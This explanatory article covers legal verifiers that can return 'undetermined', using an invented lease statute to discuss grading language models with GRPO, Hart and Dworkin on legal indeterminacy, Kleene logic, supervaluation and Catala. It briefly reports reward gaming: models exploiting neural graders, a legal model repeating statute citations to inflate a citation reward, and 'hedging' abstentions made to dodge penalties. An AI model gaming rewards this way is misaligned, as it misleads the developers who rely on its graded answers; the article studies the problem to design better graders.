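# Legal verifiers that can answer "undetermined", and how to reward a model for abstaining

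## What is a legal verifier with a third verdict?

A legal verifier is a program that checks answers to legal questions. It consists of an *encoding*, which is a statute written as executable code or logical rules, and a *solver*, which is the software that runs the encoding on the facts of a case. The verifier returns a *verdict* for each case. Developers can use it to grade a language model's legal answers during training, much as they already use answer keys to grade its mathematics.

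The simplest verifier has two verdicts, true and false. But many statutes depend on words such as "reasonable" or "good faith", which sometimes leave the outcome open even when everyone agrees about the facts. A verifier with a third verdict returns "undetermined" in those cases. The model then earns its reward by declining to answer yes or no, asking for more information, or *escalating* the case to a person with authority to decide it.

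### Statutes as programs

*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a paper on AI in benefits decisions, describes the legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which ran statutory rules as decision trees. These systems worked well on bright-line tests, such as twenty weeks of employment or a fixed dollar threshold, but failed where the law was uncertain.

In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) presented a programming language of the same name for encoding statutes. It is meant for "computational law", which covers tax, family benefits, pensions and other fields where the categories are well defined and little human judgement is expected. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code. The section first exempts the profit on the sale of a home from income tax if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph caps the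 exemption at $250,000. A later one raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and another withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it in the past two years. Statutes often state a general rule first and its exceptions later, and Catala has a construct for this. While encoding French family benefits, the team also found a bug in the official software, so encoding a statute can be useful even without a language model.

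Here is an invented statute with the same shape:

> A tenant may end the lease without penalty if the landlord entered the home with less than 24 hours' notice, or failed to make a repair within a reasonable time. This does not apply if the tenant's rent is more than 60 days overdue.

As a program, it comes to one line:

> may leave without penalty = (notice under 24 hours OR repair not made within a reasonable time) AND NOT (rent more than 60 days overdue)

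A program can check the conditions on notice and rent by comparing a number with a threshold. "Within a reasonable time" contains no number, so whoever writes the encoding must either invent one or leave the condition as a *judgment predicate*, a slot whose value the program does not compute.

### Automatic graders and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question, a grader gives the answer a numerical score (the *reward*), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader has to use little computation, because the algorithm needs a great many answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model on 512 sampled answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A program graded them by simple rules, comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one or running the model's code against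 test cases. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as the grader for these tasks, because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training. A large part of the appeal of an encoded statute is that it would give law a rule-based grader too.

The algorithm in that work was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question it samples a group of answers from the model, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and grades them all. It then converts each reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

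$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Which of these happens to an answer depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.

Training produces more of whatever the grader rewards, including things nobody wanted. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that added a reward for citing authentic statutes. The model learned to cite the same statutes repeatedly. Citations per response rose from 3.18 to 12.46, and mentions of each distinct correct and relevant statute rose from 1.21 to 4.87.

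### The settled core and the doubtful penumbra

The best-known account of why "reasonable time" is hard to encode comes from the legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words could not communicate anything unless they had some standard instances that nobody doubts, which he called the core of settled meaning. Around the core lies a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Deduction cannot settle whether these cases count as vehicles, because it can only draw conclusions after that classification has been made. For the classification itself, he wrote, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Lawyers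 say that a legal term has *open texture* when its application remains unsettled in some cases even when all the facts are known.

Hart also described a bad way of dealing with the penumbra, which programmers could also adopt. A judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (it runs on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treats these as necessary and sufficient in every context. By that test, the electric toy car is a vehicle and the bicycle is not. Hart objected that the judge has made a choice and presented it as logic.

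Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller challenged the core too, as Schauer (2008) recounts in the *New York University Law Review*. Fuller asked about a group of patriots who wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. The lease statute has the same weakness. If the landlord came in on two hours' notice because a pipe had burst, a court might well hesitate to let the tenant out of the lease. An encoding returns "true" on the assumption that the case involves no such circumstances.

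### Five cases under the lease statute

| Case | Stated facts | Verdict | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rent 75 days overdue | False | No |
| 2 | Rent paid; landlord entered on 2 hours' notice | True | Yes |
| 3 | Rent paid; proper notice; repair took 25 days | Undetermined: the law is open | Say so, or escalate |
| 4 | Landlord entered on 2 hours' notice; state of the rent not given | Undetermined: a fact is missing | Ask about the rent |
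| 5 | Proper notice; repair took 25 days; state of the rent not given | Undetermined: both problems | Ask about the rent, and warn that the answer may stay open |

Cases 1 and 2 are *determinate cases*, meaning that the encoded law and the stated facts fix the answer. The statute contains the word "reasonable", but that word doesn't affect either case. In case 1 the tenant loses because the rent is overdue, however quickly the landlord made repairs. In case 2 the short notice decides the case by itself. So it would be a mistake to treat every case under a provision as undetermined because one of its terms is vague.

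The outcome of case 3 depends on whether 25 days was a reasonable time. We assume the description includes whatever else a lawyer would want to know, such as what broke, when the landlord heard about it, and how hard it was to find a plumber, so that the difficulty can't be attributed to missing facts. One competent lawyer could still argue that 25 days was reasonable and another that it was not. Each position is an *admissible reading*, a way of applying the open term that a competent lawyer could defend under current law, and the two readings lead to opposite outcomes.

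The problem in Case 4 is a *missing fact*, not vagueness. The law is clear that a tenant whose landlord entered on two hours' notice may leave if she has paid her rent, and may not if it is 75 days late. The description omits whether she has paid, which a single question to her would resolve.

Case 5 combines the two difficulties, and they interact. Asking whether the tenant has paid is worthwhile, but it may not settle the case. If the rent turns out to be 75 days overdue, the case becomes case 1 and the answer is no. If the tenant has paid, it becomes case 3 and stays open.

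A bare "undetermined" would therefore cover situations that call for different responses. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), which proposes a rule for when a machine may make a flat public assertion, has a third status, "U", partly for this reason, and requires each "U" to carry a reason class. One class marks cases where the permitted grounds support both sides. The paper offers a design, not a trained model, but the labels in the table follow the same principle.

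### How a two-valued grader produces false certainty

Suppose the verifier has only two verdicts. The programmer needs a number for "reasonable time" and chooses 14 days, so Case 3 comes out true because 25 days is over the limit. Suppose also that GRPO samples 16 answers from the model, of which 8 tell the tenant she may leave, 6 tell her she may not, and 2 explain that the law does not settle the point. The first 8 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each "yes" has an advantage of +1 and every other answer has an advantage of −1. Training therefore discourages the 2 answers a careful lawyer would have given as strongly as it discourages a flat "no".

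If the programmer had chosen 30 days, training would have favoured "no" on the same facts, again over the careful answers. After enough rounds, the model answers such questions confidently because of a number that appears nowhere in the statute.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) finds a related assumption in how some judges have begun to consult chatbots. The American judge Kevin Newsom, for example, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of terms such as "landscaping", which presupposes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Much of the criticism has been about the models' reliability, but the paper focuses on the assumption that a single answer exists. Training a model with a two-valued grader builds in the same assumption.

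The developer could leave out cases like case 3. The SARA dataset, a collection of tax problems, partly does this. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), its creators took nine sections of the US tax code, edited them to make them "self-contained and unambiguous", and translated every statute and case by hand into the logic language Prolog. This is sensible for testing whether a model can follow rules. But every question has an answer, so a model trained only on such questions has no chance to learn what to do with a real tenant and a 25-day repair.

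Researchers who predict court decisions face a similar problem. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) notes that most earlier work treated past outcomes as fixed, objective labels, even though nobody can know how a court would have ruled on a case that the parties settled. Its experiments found that how such labels are treated can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

### Two kinds of abstention

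A model can abstain because the law does not settle the case or because the model cannot work out the answer. *Abstention on the law* is a claim about the law, so it can be right or wrong. It is right in case 3 but wrong in case 1, where 75 days of unpaid rent decides the matter. *Abstention from ignorance* reports the model's own limits. A weak model might abstain in case 1 because it lost track of the exception, and that report would be accurate even though any lawyer could answer the question.

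Legal theory has a version of this distinction. *The Order of Physical Law* (2025) separates epistemological indeterminacy, where a legal relation exists but observers lack knowledge of it, from ontological indeterminacy, where even complete knowledge of the relevant facts and law would not determine people's rights and obligations. A better model or a longer search might resolve case 1, but neither would resolve case 3, which stays open until somebody with authority decides it.

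The difference matters for training because a verifier can check whether the law settles a case, but not what the model knows. Whether the law settles a case depends on the encoding and the stated facts, so the verifier can mark "the law leaves this open" as correct in case 3 and incorrect in case 1. However, a model that abstains in case 3 because it is confused may give nearly the same answer as one that has compared both readings, and receive the same reward. A model may also abstain in a determinate case to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer, which is called *hedging*.

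### What exists so far

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a language model trained with both an encoded statute that returns one of three verdicts and a reward for abstaining on questions of law, though each part exists separately.

One kind of legal verifier with a third verdict encodes the law in a way that tolerates vague terms. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a logic-programming tool of this kind for criminal law, though its results are not used to train a model. In one example, the line between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. The law gives no measure for this, so the program lists several possible levels and returns a separate solution for each. New evidence, such as a photograph showing a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, can then rule out some of the levels.

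Other work applies reinforcement learning to legal questions with different kinds of graders. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses GRPO with a weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, format and legal validity, with another language model providing the legal validity reward. *LegalOne* (2026) rewards plain accuracy on one of its case-analysis tasks and uses a language model with reference answers to judge others.

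Most work on rewarding abstention comes from outside law. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) rewards a model for declining under-specified questions and penalises it for declining well-defined ones, again with a language model as judge. *VeriLogic* (2026) is closer to a formal verifier. It trains a model on logic problems whose possible answers include "Unknown" and checks the model's proofs. It does not count a failure to prove either side as a verified "Unknown". Within law, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built reward models that score abstention above answering when the retrieved passages do not contain the answer. They created these examples by removing the supporting passage. The model therefore lacks evidence, as in case 4, though the law may be entirely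 settled.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) is the closest proposal to the whole idea. It proposes having a language model translate statutes into an extension of Catala and training it with GRPO on a formal checker's reports. The reward is for the code the model writes, not its answers to cases like the five above, and it gives no credit for abstaining. The language model still handles open-textured questions, such as whether an activity is "economic in nature" under American constitutional law. The checker confirms only that the analysis addressed them at the right stage and that the reasoning from there is valid. Heydari and Leowald say they have not benchmarked the architecture and offer it as a theoretical foundation.

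## Is "undetermined" ever the correct legal answer?

The design rewards a model for answering that the law does not settle a case, so it matters whether that answer can be true. Legal philosophers disagree. Hart thought that some cases have no answer until a judge decides them. Ronald Dworkin, his most prominent critic, thought that nearly every case has a right answer, even if it is hard to find. If Dworkin is right, "the law leaves this open" is almost certainly the wrong answer about the 25-day repair in case 3, and training rewards the model for giving it.

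### Hart: the judge has to choose

Hart wrote that whoever classifies a case outside the settled core of a legal term makes a decision "which is not dictated to him". In a stronger statement quoted by a University of Oxford law blog, he denied that there is "one uniquely correct answer to be found" when authorities have to use their discretion under a rule. He thought they could find a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests.

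*H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes a paper from November 1956 in which Hart places discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. A judge in case 3 can therefore reason well or badly about whether 25 days was too long, but two judges who reason well may reach opposite results without either misreading the existing law. On this view, the law does not settle whether the tenant may leave until the court rules, so "undetermined" is an accurate answer before then.

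### Dworkin: a right answer that nobody can prove

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is split over whether Sunday signing is sacrilegious. Dworkin defended the view, which he called unpopular, that the question may well have a right answer.

Someone who denies this might mean that the law has a third category between valid and invalid, as middle age lies between youth and old age. Dworkin imagines a law under which contracts are valid if both parties are over 21, invalid if either is under 16, and "inchoate" if the younger is between 16 and 20, in which case the judge may enforce the contract or not. But lawyers don't speak of inchoate contracts. They treat "not valid" as the negation of "valid". Other parts of the law do have a middle category.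 If a statute allows a sentence of three to five years, the judge has no duty to impose either the maximum or the minimum. A programmer can encode that discretion directly, and "the judge may choose" is then a determinate answer that involves no vague term.

The third verdict needs a different claim, which is that the law has only two categories, but in some cases neither "the contract is valid" nor "the contract is not valid" is true. Dworkin considered three arguments for this claim.

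One is that "sacrilegious" is vague. Dworkin replied that the meaning of a statute's words does not alone determine its effect, because lawyers also have rules for interpreting vague words. A legal system could have a rule that a vague statute changes the law only in the cases it indisputably covers. Dworkin did not recommend this rule, but its possibility shows that a vague word need not leave the law vague. Under such a rule, the answer in case 3 would be no, since the delay was not indisputably unreasonable. An encoding that omitted the rule would return "undetermined" in a case that the law decides.

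Another argument comes from legal positivism, the family of theories on which law exists only because of something people have done, such as issuing a command or accepting a rule. If nobody has done anything that settles the Sunday question, perhaps neither answer is true. Dworkin compared this to a group of scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, so many questions about David have no answer. Under looser rules, they may also assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote, and very few questions lack an answer. Which version of the exercise a legal system resembles depends on how its lawyers and judges argue, and Dworkin thought ours resembles the looser one. A solver working from an encoded statute always follows the strict rules, because it derives only what follows from the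 code. So if Dworkin is right about legal practice, the solver will often find no answer where the law has one.

The argument Dworkin considered most influential is that reasonable lawyers can know all the facts and still disagree, and neither side can prove its case, so perhaps neither side's claim is true. He objected that this assumes a claim can be true only if it has a proof that every rational person who understood it would have to accept. The Copperfield scholars have reasons for their claims, and can tell strong arguments from weak ones, without proofs of that kind. He proposed that the true answer in law is the one that follows from the best justification of the settled law. That justification has to fit the settled law, and if two fit equally well, the morally superior one is better. He accepted that ties could occur but thought that in a developed legal system they would be "so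 rare as to be exotic".

This position depends heavily on a view about morality. Guest (2016) explains in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* that Dworkin takes legal arguments to be arguments of political morality, so his theory requires right answers to most evaluative questions. A moral sceptic could accept all his points about vague words and still expect more ties than he does. Searching the law reports can't settle the matter because, as Dworkin pointed out, judges argue in each opinion that one side has the better case, and other lawyers would dispute any example of a tie.

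Dworkin's view seems least convincing where a standard concerns a quantity. The principles behind tenant protection may well favour a tenant whose heating failed in January over one whose cupboard door sticks, but it is harder to see how they could make 25 days too long and 24 days acceptable. He accepted that even the loose Copperfield game has some questions with no right answer, such as David's blood type, because nothing in the novel bears on them. He could still reply that a court only has to decide the case in front of it, with all its details, and never has to find the exact day when a delay becomes too long.

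### Juridical bivalence

Courts talk as if every legal claim either holds or does not. A defendant is guilty or not guilty, and a contract is valid or invalid. Legal theorists call this principle *juridical bivalence*. *Juridical Bivalence and The Rule of Law* (Paes, 2026) contrasts two attitudes to it. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott describes it as a way of treating people, in which courts act as if each legal standard either applied or did not. According to Paes, Dworkin went further in *Law's Empire* (1986) and took the fact that the law treats a marriage as valid or invalid to support the view that it really is one or the other. If bivalence is only what Endicott describes, it is a feature of legal procedure, and case 3 may have had no answer before the court supplied one.

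Paes herself objects that all-or-nothing decisions can be disproportionate and hard to justify. Her extreme example is the "Bloody Code" of eighteenth-century England, which prescribed death for offences of very different seriousness. She wants the law to make more use of degrees. Under the old American rule of contributory negligence, for instance, an injured person who was partly at fault recovered nothing. All but four states have replaced it with a rule that divides liability according to fault. She compares the difference to naming the colour teal, where the choice is arbitrary if the only options are blue and green but can be close if there are ten shades to pick from.

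However, Paes still treats the question of whether a legal standard applies at all as bivalent: it either applies or it doesn't. She also doubts that an indeterminate application shows that the standard itself is non-bivalent. So her paper supports graded remedies more than a third verdict. If the lease statute reduced the rent in proportion to the delay, instead of setting when the tenant may walk out, less would depend on a single yes or no.

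### Why courts must decide anyway

A court generally cannot answer "undetermined". Article 4 of the French Civil Code, for example, makes a judge liable to prosecution for refusing to decide on the ground that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Lawyers call such a refusal a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". The prohibition is practical, because a tenant and landlord in a dispute need to know who owes what, and a refusal would leave one of them bearing the loss without a reason.

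Courts always reach an answer, but that doesn't mean the law already contained it, as Endicott (2007) explains in *Adjudication and the Law*. When judges say "we hold that the defendant is liable", they may be enforcing a liability that already existed or imposing a new one. They usually don't specify which, and they may not have either in mind.

Endicott takes an example from Dworkin. Eleven companies carelessly sold the same harmful drug, and it injured Mrs Sorenson, who cannot show whose pills she took. Her lawyers ask for damages from each company in proportion to its share of the market. Suppose no existing rule gives her a right to this. Dworkin argued that Hart would then have to say the law is against her. Endicott replies that the law may also give the court the power to make a new rule and apply it to her case. If the court uses that power, she wins lawfully, though she had no right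 to the money when she was injured. This need not be unfair to the companies, because they already had a duty to take care and had broken it.

Endicott would distinguish old law from new by asking which of the court's reasons judges were already legally bound to act on before the decision. A developer who turns past rulings into training labels skips that question. If a court has held that a 25-day repair took too long, the developer may record "true" for that case, even though the law was open when the tenant asked. The ruling can still help settle similar later cases.

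A court has a duty to decide a case, but a lawyer advising a tenant may tell her that her case could go either way, and so may a model advising her. If a public agency uses the model to make decisions, though, an abstention only postpones the decision, and the agency has to pass the case to an official who can resolve it.

### Where does the penumbra begin?

A three-valued encoding might replace the invented 14-day limit with two limits, returning "timely" up to 10 days, "undetermined" from 11 to 40, and "late" after that. These limits are invented too, since the statute mentions neither, although the encoding looks more faithful to it. Philosophers call this difficulty *higher-order vagueness*. Some delays are neither clearly reasonable nor clearly unreasonable, and for others it is unclear whether they belong in that group. An 11-day repair might be one of these others, in which case "undetermined"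 is not clearly correct for it, just as neither "timely" nor "late" is clearly correct for the 25-day repair.

The word "reasonable" makes this worse. Asgeirsson (2012), in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, sets out Endicott's explanation. "Tall" depends on one measurable quantity, but "reasonable" depends on several that have no common unit. For a repair, these might include the length of the delay, the hardship to the tenant and the landlord's effort. It may be impossible to rank fifteen days without heating against forty days with a sticking door, so nobody can line up all the cases and mark where the reasonable ones stop. Endicott calls this "extravagant vagueness". With such terms, the indeterminate cases begin to crowd out the determinate ones.

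Adding more verdicts does not help, because a fourth one, "possibly undetermined", would need boundaries of its own. Paes quotes the philosopher Diana Raffman on the extreme case, a scale with infinitely many degrees of truth. Every tiny difference between two cases would then produce a different evaluation, and an arbitrary boundary would separate each case from the next.

Dworkin met the same problem when he discussed rules for vague statutes. Suppose judges must treat a contract as not sacrilegious unless it is true that it is sacrilegious. An opponent objects that it may be unclear whether this is true. Dworkin answered that if every statement is true, false or neither, then a statement that is neither is certainly not true, so the rule applies. He admitted in a footnote that a judge might still be unsure which contracts the rule covers. But he thought this uncertainty was a problem for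 his opponents, because they have to show that a disputed contract is neither sacrilegious nor not sacrilegious, rather than a hard case that has an answer.

This difficulty also affects verifiers. The solver always returns exactly one verdict, so it is more precise than the law near the edge of the penumbra. Developers therefore have reason to be careful with cases near the edge, but not every open case is doubtful. Lawyers may agree that the 25-day repair is arguable even if they cannot agree whether the 11-day repair is.

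### What the verdict can mean

For Hart, "undetermined" in case 3 describes the state of the law. For Dworkin, it can mean only that competent lawyers disagree, or that the encoding cannot reach the answer. These are more modest claims, but he could accept both of them, since he expected competent people to disagree about hard cases. The two views therefore support much of the same design:

| Part of the design | On Hart's view | On Dworkin's view |
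|---|---|---|
| Grading yes or no in cases 1 and 2 | Sound, if the encoding is right | Sound, if the encoding is right |
| Rewarding a question about the rent in case 4 | Sound | Sound |
| Rewarding "competent lawyers could argue this either way" in case 3 | Sound | Sound |
| Rewarding "the law has no answer" in case 3 | Sound | Almost always rewards a falsehood |
| Penalising a flat "yes" in case 3 | Sound: the law does not yet say so | Penalises overconfidence, but perhaps also the right answer |
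| Escalating case 3 | An official makes the choice | An official looks for the answer |

A developer can avoid most of the dispute by rewarding wording that is true whichever philosopher is right. In case 3, that wording could be "Lawyers could defend either answer, and the encoded rules do not decide between them."

Heydari and Leowald suggest that programmers could also accommodate Dworkin by interpreting the law before encoding it. For example, a commitment to individual rights might lead a programmer to treat individuals rather than groups as the basic units of the encoding. This could improve the general structure, but the solver still could not determine whether 25 days was reasonable. Someone would have to weigh the principles in each case, so the encoding would still need the judgment predicate.

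The wording does not settle how to treat a response that argues for one side. For example, a response might conclude that 25 days was probably too long, giving reasons and acknowledging that a court could disagree. Dworkin would regard this as an attempt to find the right answer, and Hart would recognise the kind of reasoning a judge needs when the rules don't decide a case. A grader that accepts only abstention in case 3 would penalise this response.

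## How does an encoded statute compute with a third value?

Call the lease statute's three conditions N (less than 24 hours' notice), R (repair not made within a reasonable time) and A (arrears of more than 60 days). The tenant may leave without penalty if

> (N or R) and not A

R is a judgment predicate, so in case 3, the 25-day repair, the program has no value for it. The programmer can give R the value "undetermined", but then has to define what "and", "or" and "not" do with it.

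### Kleene's tables

The usual definition is strong Kleene logic, after the logician Stephen Kleene. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, set out its rules. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves "undetermined" as it is. "And" and "or" work as follows, and the order of X and Y makes no difference:

| X | Y | X and Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
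| True | Undetermined | Undetermined | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Undetermined | False | False | Undetermined |
| False | False | False | False |

It helps to think of "undetermined" as a blank that could turn out either way. "False and blank" is false however the blank turns out, while "true and blank" depends on the blank. Here are the first three lease cases:

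| Case | N | R | A | N or R | not A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rent 75 days overdue | Undetermined | Undetermined | True | Undetermined | False | False |
| 2. Rent paid; 2 hours' notice | True | Undetermined | False | True | True | True |
| 3. Rent paid; proper notice; 25-day repair | False | Undetermined | False | Undetermined | True | Undetermined |

R is undetermined in all three cases, but it affects the verdict only in case 3. Of the four combinations of N and A, R matters only in the one where the landlord gave proper notice and the rent is not overdue. A developer can work this out from the formula before seeing any cases.

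The tables don't record why a value is missing. In case 4 nobody has mentioned the rent, so A is undetermined and so is the verdict, even though the law is clear.

### Where the tables fail

Suppose the same statute sets an exit fee. One section waives the fee if the tenant gave a month's warning and the landlord made repairs within a reasonable time. A later section waives it if the landlord did not make repairs within a reasonable time. Our tenant with the 25-day repair gave a month's warning, so she owes no fee whether or not 25 days was reasonable. The first section waives it if the time was reasonable, and the later section waives it if it was not.

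Kleene's tables miss this. With M for the month's warning, the formula is

> fee waived = (M and not R) or R

M is true and R is undetermined, so "M and not R" is undetermined, and "undetermined or undetermined" is undetermined. But both undetermined values come from R, so whichever way a lawyer reads "reasonable", one is true and the other is false. When the program evaluates the "or", it has only the two undetermined values and no record of how they are connected.

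Two different terms can also be connected. If another section doubles the tenant's compensation for "gross" delay, lawyers might dispute whether a delay was unreasonable and whether it was gross, but none could sensibly call it both gross and reasonable. The tables still return "undetermined" for "gross and reasonable" whenever both terms are open.

A false "undetermined" from the verifier harms training. A model might give the best available answer, "You owe no fee, whichever way a court sees the delay", and a verifier that accepts only an abstention would mark it wrong.

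The tables can err only by returning "undetermined" when the formula has a definite answer. They return true or false only when no way of filling the blanks could change the result, so those verdicts are safe. The tables are exact when each open term appears once in the formula and the open terms are independent of each other. The lease formula meets both conditions, but the fee formula does not, because R appears twice.

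### Checking every reading

The remedy is to assign the third value only at the end. The program takes each admissible reading of the open terms, runs the statute in ordinary true-or-false logic, and compares the results. The verdict is "true" if the claim is true on every reading, "false" if it is false on every reading, and "undetermined" otherwise. For the fee, this method returns "true", because both readings of "reasonable" lead to a waiver. Philosophers call the method *supervaluation*, and *Intransitivity and Vagueness* credits the idea to Bas van Fraassen (1968) and Kit Fine (1975).

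List and colleagues discuss a legal case from nineteenth-century New York in which an inspector of fish oil claimed $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. In everyday speech, sea creatures were called fish, so whale oil was fish oil, but the defendant relied on the scientific classification of whales as mammals. The court sided with the inspector. If both readings are admissible, supervaluation makes the sentence "whale oil is fish oil" neither true nor false.

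Some philosophers object that supervaluation counts "the king is bald or not bald" as true even when neither half is true. They think the whole should be as unsettled as its parts. This objection seems minor for the tenant, who wants to know whether she owes the fee. If she asks which section waives it, the verdict is again "undetermined", which is correct.

A developer might prefer to go with the majority of readings. The trouble is that majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose a refund requires both an unreasonable delay and serious hardship, and three lawyers read the terms differently:

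| | Unreasonable delay? | Serious hardship? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the refund that follows from them. Requiring 90% agreement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If one of ten lawyers rejects the first condition and another rejects the second, each condition passes with 90%, but only 80% accept the refund.

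List and colleagues prove that supervaluation is the only rule that satisfies five conditions. The rule must work whatever the readings are, match the readings when they are all identical, and accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. It must also judge each statement only by its truth value under each reading, and give every reading some influence. No rule can meet all five conditions and also return true or false every time. If the developer insists on true or false and gives up the last condition, a single reading has to decide every answer. In the verifier with a 14-day limit for repairs, the programmer's reading does this.

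When every reading must agree, one eccentric reading is enough to turn a clear case into an "undetermined" one, so the verifier's answers depend heavily on which readings the developer admits.

### Two questions for a solver

With ten independent yes-or-no judgment predicates there are 1,024 combinations to check, and with twenty there are more than a million. A program doesn't have to go through them one by one. A satisfiability solver takes a set of logical statements and reports whether any assignment of values makes them all true. The verifier can ask it two questions:

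1. Are the rules and facts consistent with the claim?
2. Are they consistent with the negation of the claim?

| Consistent with the claim? | Consistent with its negation? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| No | No | Error: the rules and facts contradict each other |

In case 3, the solver can satisfy "the tenant may leave" by setting R to true, and its negation by setting R to false, so the verdict is undetermined. In case 1, the overdue rent rules out the claim whatever the value of R. The negation of the exit-fee claim would require R to be both true and false, so that claim is true.

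*Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, a paper about analysing how programs use memory, describes a similar procedure. The procedure returns 1 if the claim follows from the available information, 0 if its negation follows, and ½ otherwise. It is more precise than combining values step by step, and when it returns ½, no sound method could have got a definite answer from the same information.

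The programmer has to write down any connections between open terms, such as "a gross delay is never reasonable". Otherwise the solver will consider combinations that no lawyer would defend, and return "undetermined" because of them.

The result also depends on whether the encoding uses "if" or "if and only if". Suppose the programmer writes only that the tenant may leave *if* (N or R) and not A. In case 1 the overdue rent stops this rule from applying, but the encoding doesn't imply that she may *not* leave. Both questions therefore get a "yes", and the verifier answers "undetermined" in an easy case. To get the right verdict, the programmer must add that these are the only grounds for leaving. That is itself a claim about the law, and it would be false if another statute supplied a further ground.

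The Catala compiler already checks a small class of legal ambiguities in a similar way. A period of one month from 31 January has no obvious end, because there is no 31 February. A program could round down to the last day of February or up to 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes a compiler feature that tries to prove or disprove that a result is the same under every rounding. If it is, the ambiguity is harmless. Sometimes the law specifies the rounding. Heydari and Leowald note that under German law, such a period ends on the last day of the month.

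### Catala: values, conflicts and gaps

Catala, the language for encoding statutes, does not have a third truth value. It does have two special outcomes that look as if they might do the same job. Its basic unit is the *default expression*, which contains a list of exceptions, a condition called the justification, and a consequence. Merigoux and colleagues give these rules for evaluating it:

- If exactly one exception produces a value, that value is the result.
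- If two or more exceptions produce values, the result is a *conflict error* and the whole program stops.
- If no exception produces a value and the justification is true, the result is the consequence.
- If no exception produces a value and the justification is false, the result is an *empty error*. An enclosing default expression can catch this error and try its other rules.

For the lease, the justification is "N or R", the consequence is "may leave", and the one exception returns "may not leave" if the rent is more than 60 days overdue. In case 1 the exception applies, so the tenant may not leave. In case 2 the exception produces nothing, and the short notice makes the justification true, so the tenant may leave.

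In Heydari and Leowald's legal interpretation of these outcomes, a value is a determinate conclusion, a conflict shows an ambiguity "requiring open-textured resolution", and emptiness shows a gap in the statute. Merigoux and colleagues instead regard conflicts as a sign of a programming mistake or a fatal flaw in the law.

A conflict can arise without any vague words. Suppose the lease statute had a second exception, under which a tenant may always leave if the council has officially declared her home unsafe. If her rent is also 75 days overdue, one exception lets her leave and the other forbids it. Every term is precise, but the statute does not rank the two exceptions.

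*Reasoning About Legal Concepts with Propositional Dependence Logic* (Hornung, 2025) gives a real example from the Dutch railways. An unfolded folding bike may travel with a bike ticket, but a cargo bike used for carrying goods may not travel at all. Folding cargo bikes exist, and the rules do not settle whether an unfolded one may travel. "Undetermined" might well be the right verdict for it, but the cause is a conflict between the two rules, which knowing exactly what "folding" and "cargo" mean would not resolve.

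Still, Heydari and Leowald are partly right, because some conflicts do come from open texture. *XAI-LAW*, which encodes parts of Italian criminal law, reports two rulings that disagree about whether the general word "illness" covers neck pain. Italy's highest court held in 2008 that it does, and a lower court in Bari held in 2022 that neck pain is merely pain. One principle of interpretation prefers the higher court and another prefers the later decision, so the encoding marks the result as a contradiction.

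Conflict errors can also be false alarms. Suppose two exceptions apply and both allow the tenant to leave. The result is the same whichever exception has priority, just as it made no difference which section waived the fee. Under the rules above, Catala still stops with a conflict, because it counts the exceptions that produce a value and does not compare the values.

Case 3 produces neither kind of error in the way the interpretation would need. If R is an input that nobody has supplied, the program stops when it tries to read R. The outcome is worse if the programmer wrote a rule only for the clear cases, such as "a delay of more than 40 days is unreasonable". Conditions in Catala are false unless a rule makes them true, so the program treats the 25-day delay as reasonable and returns a definite "no".

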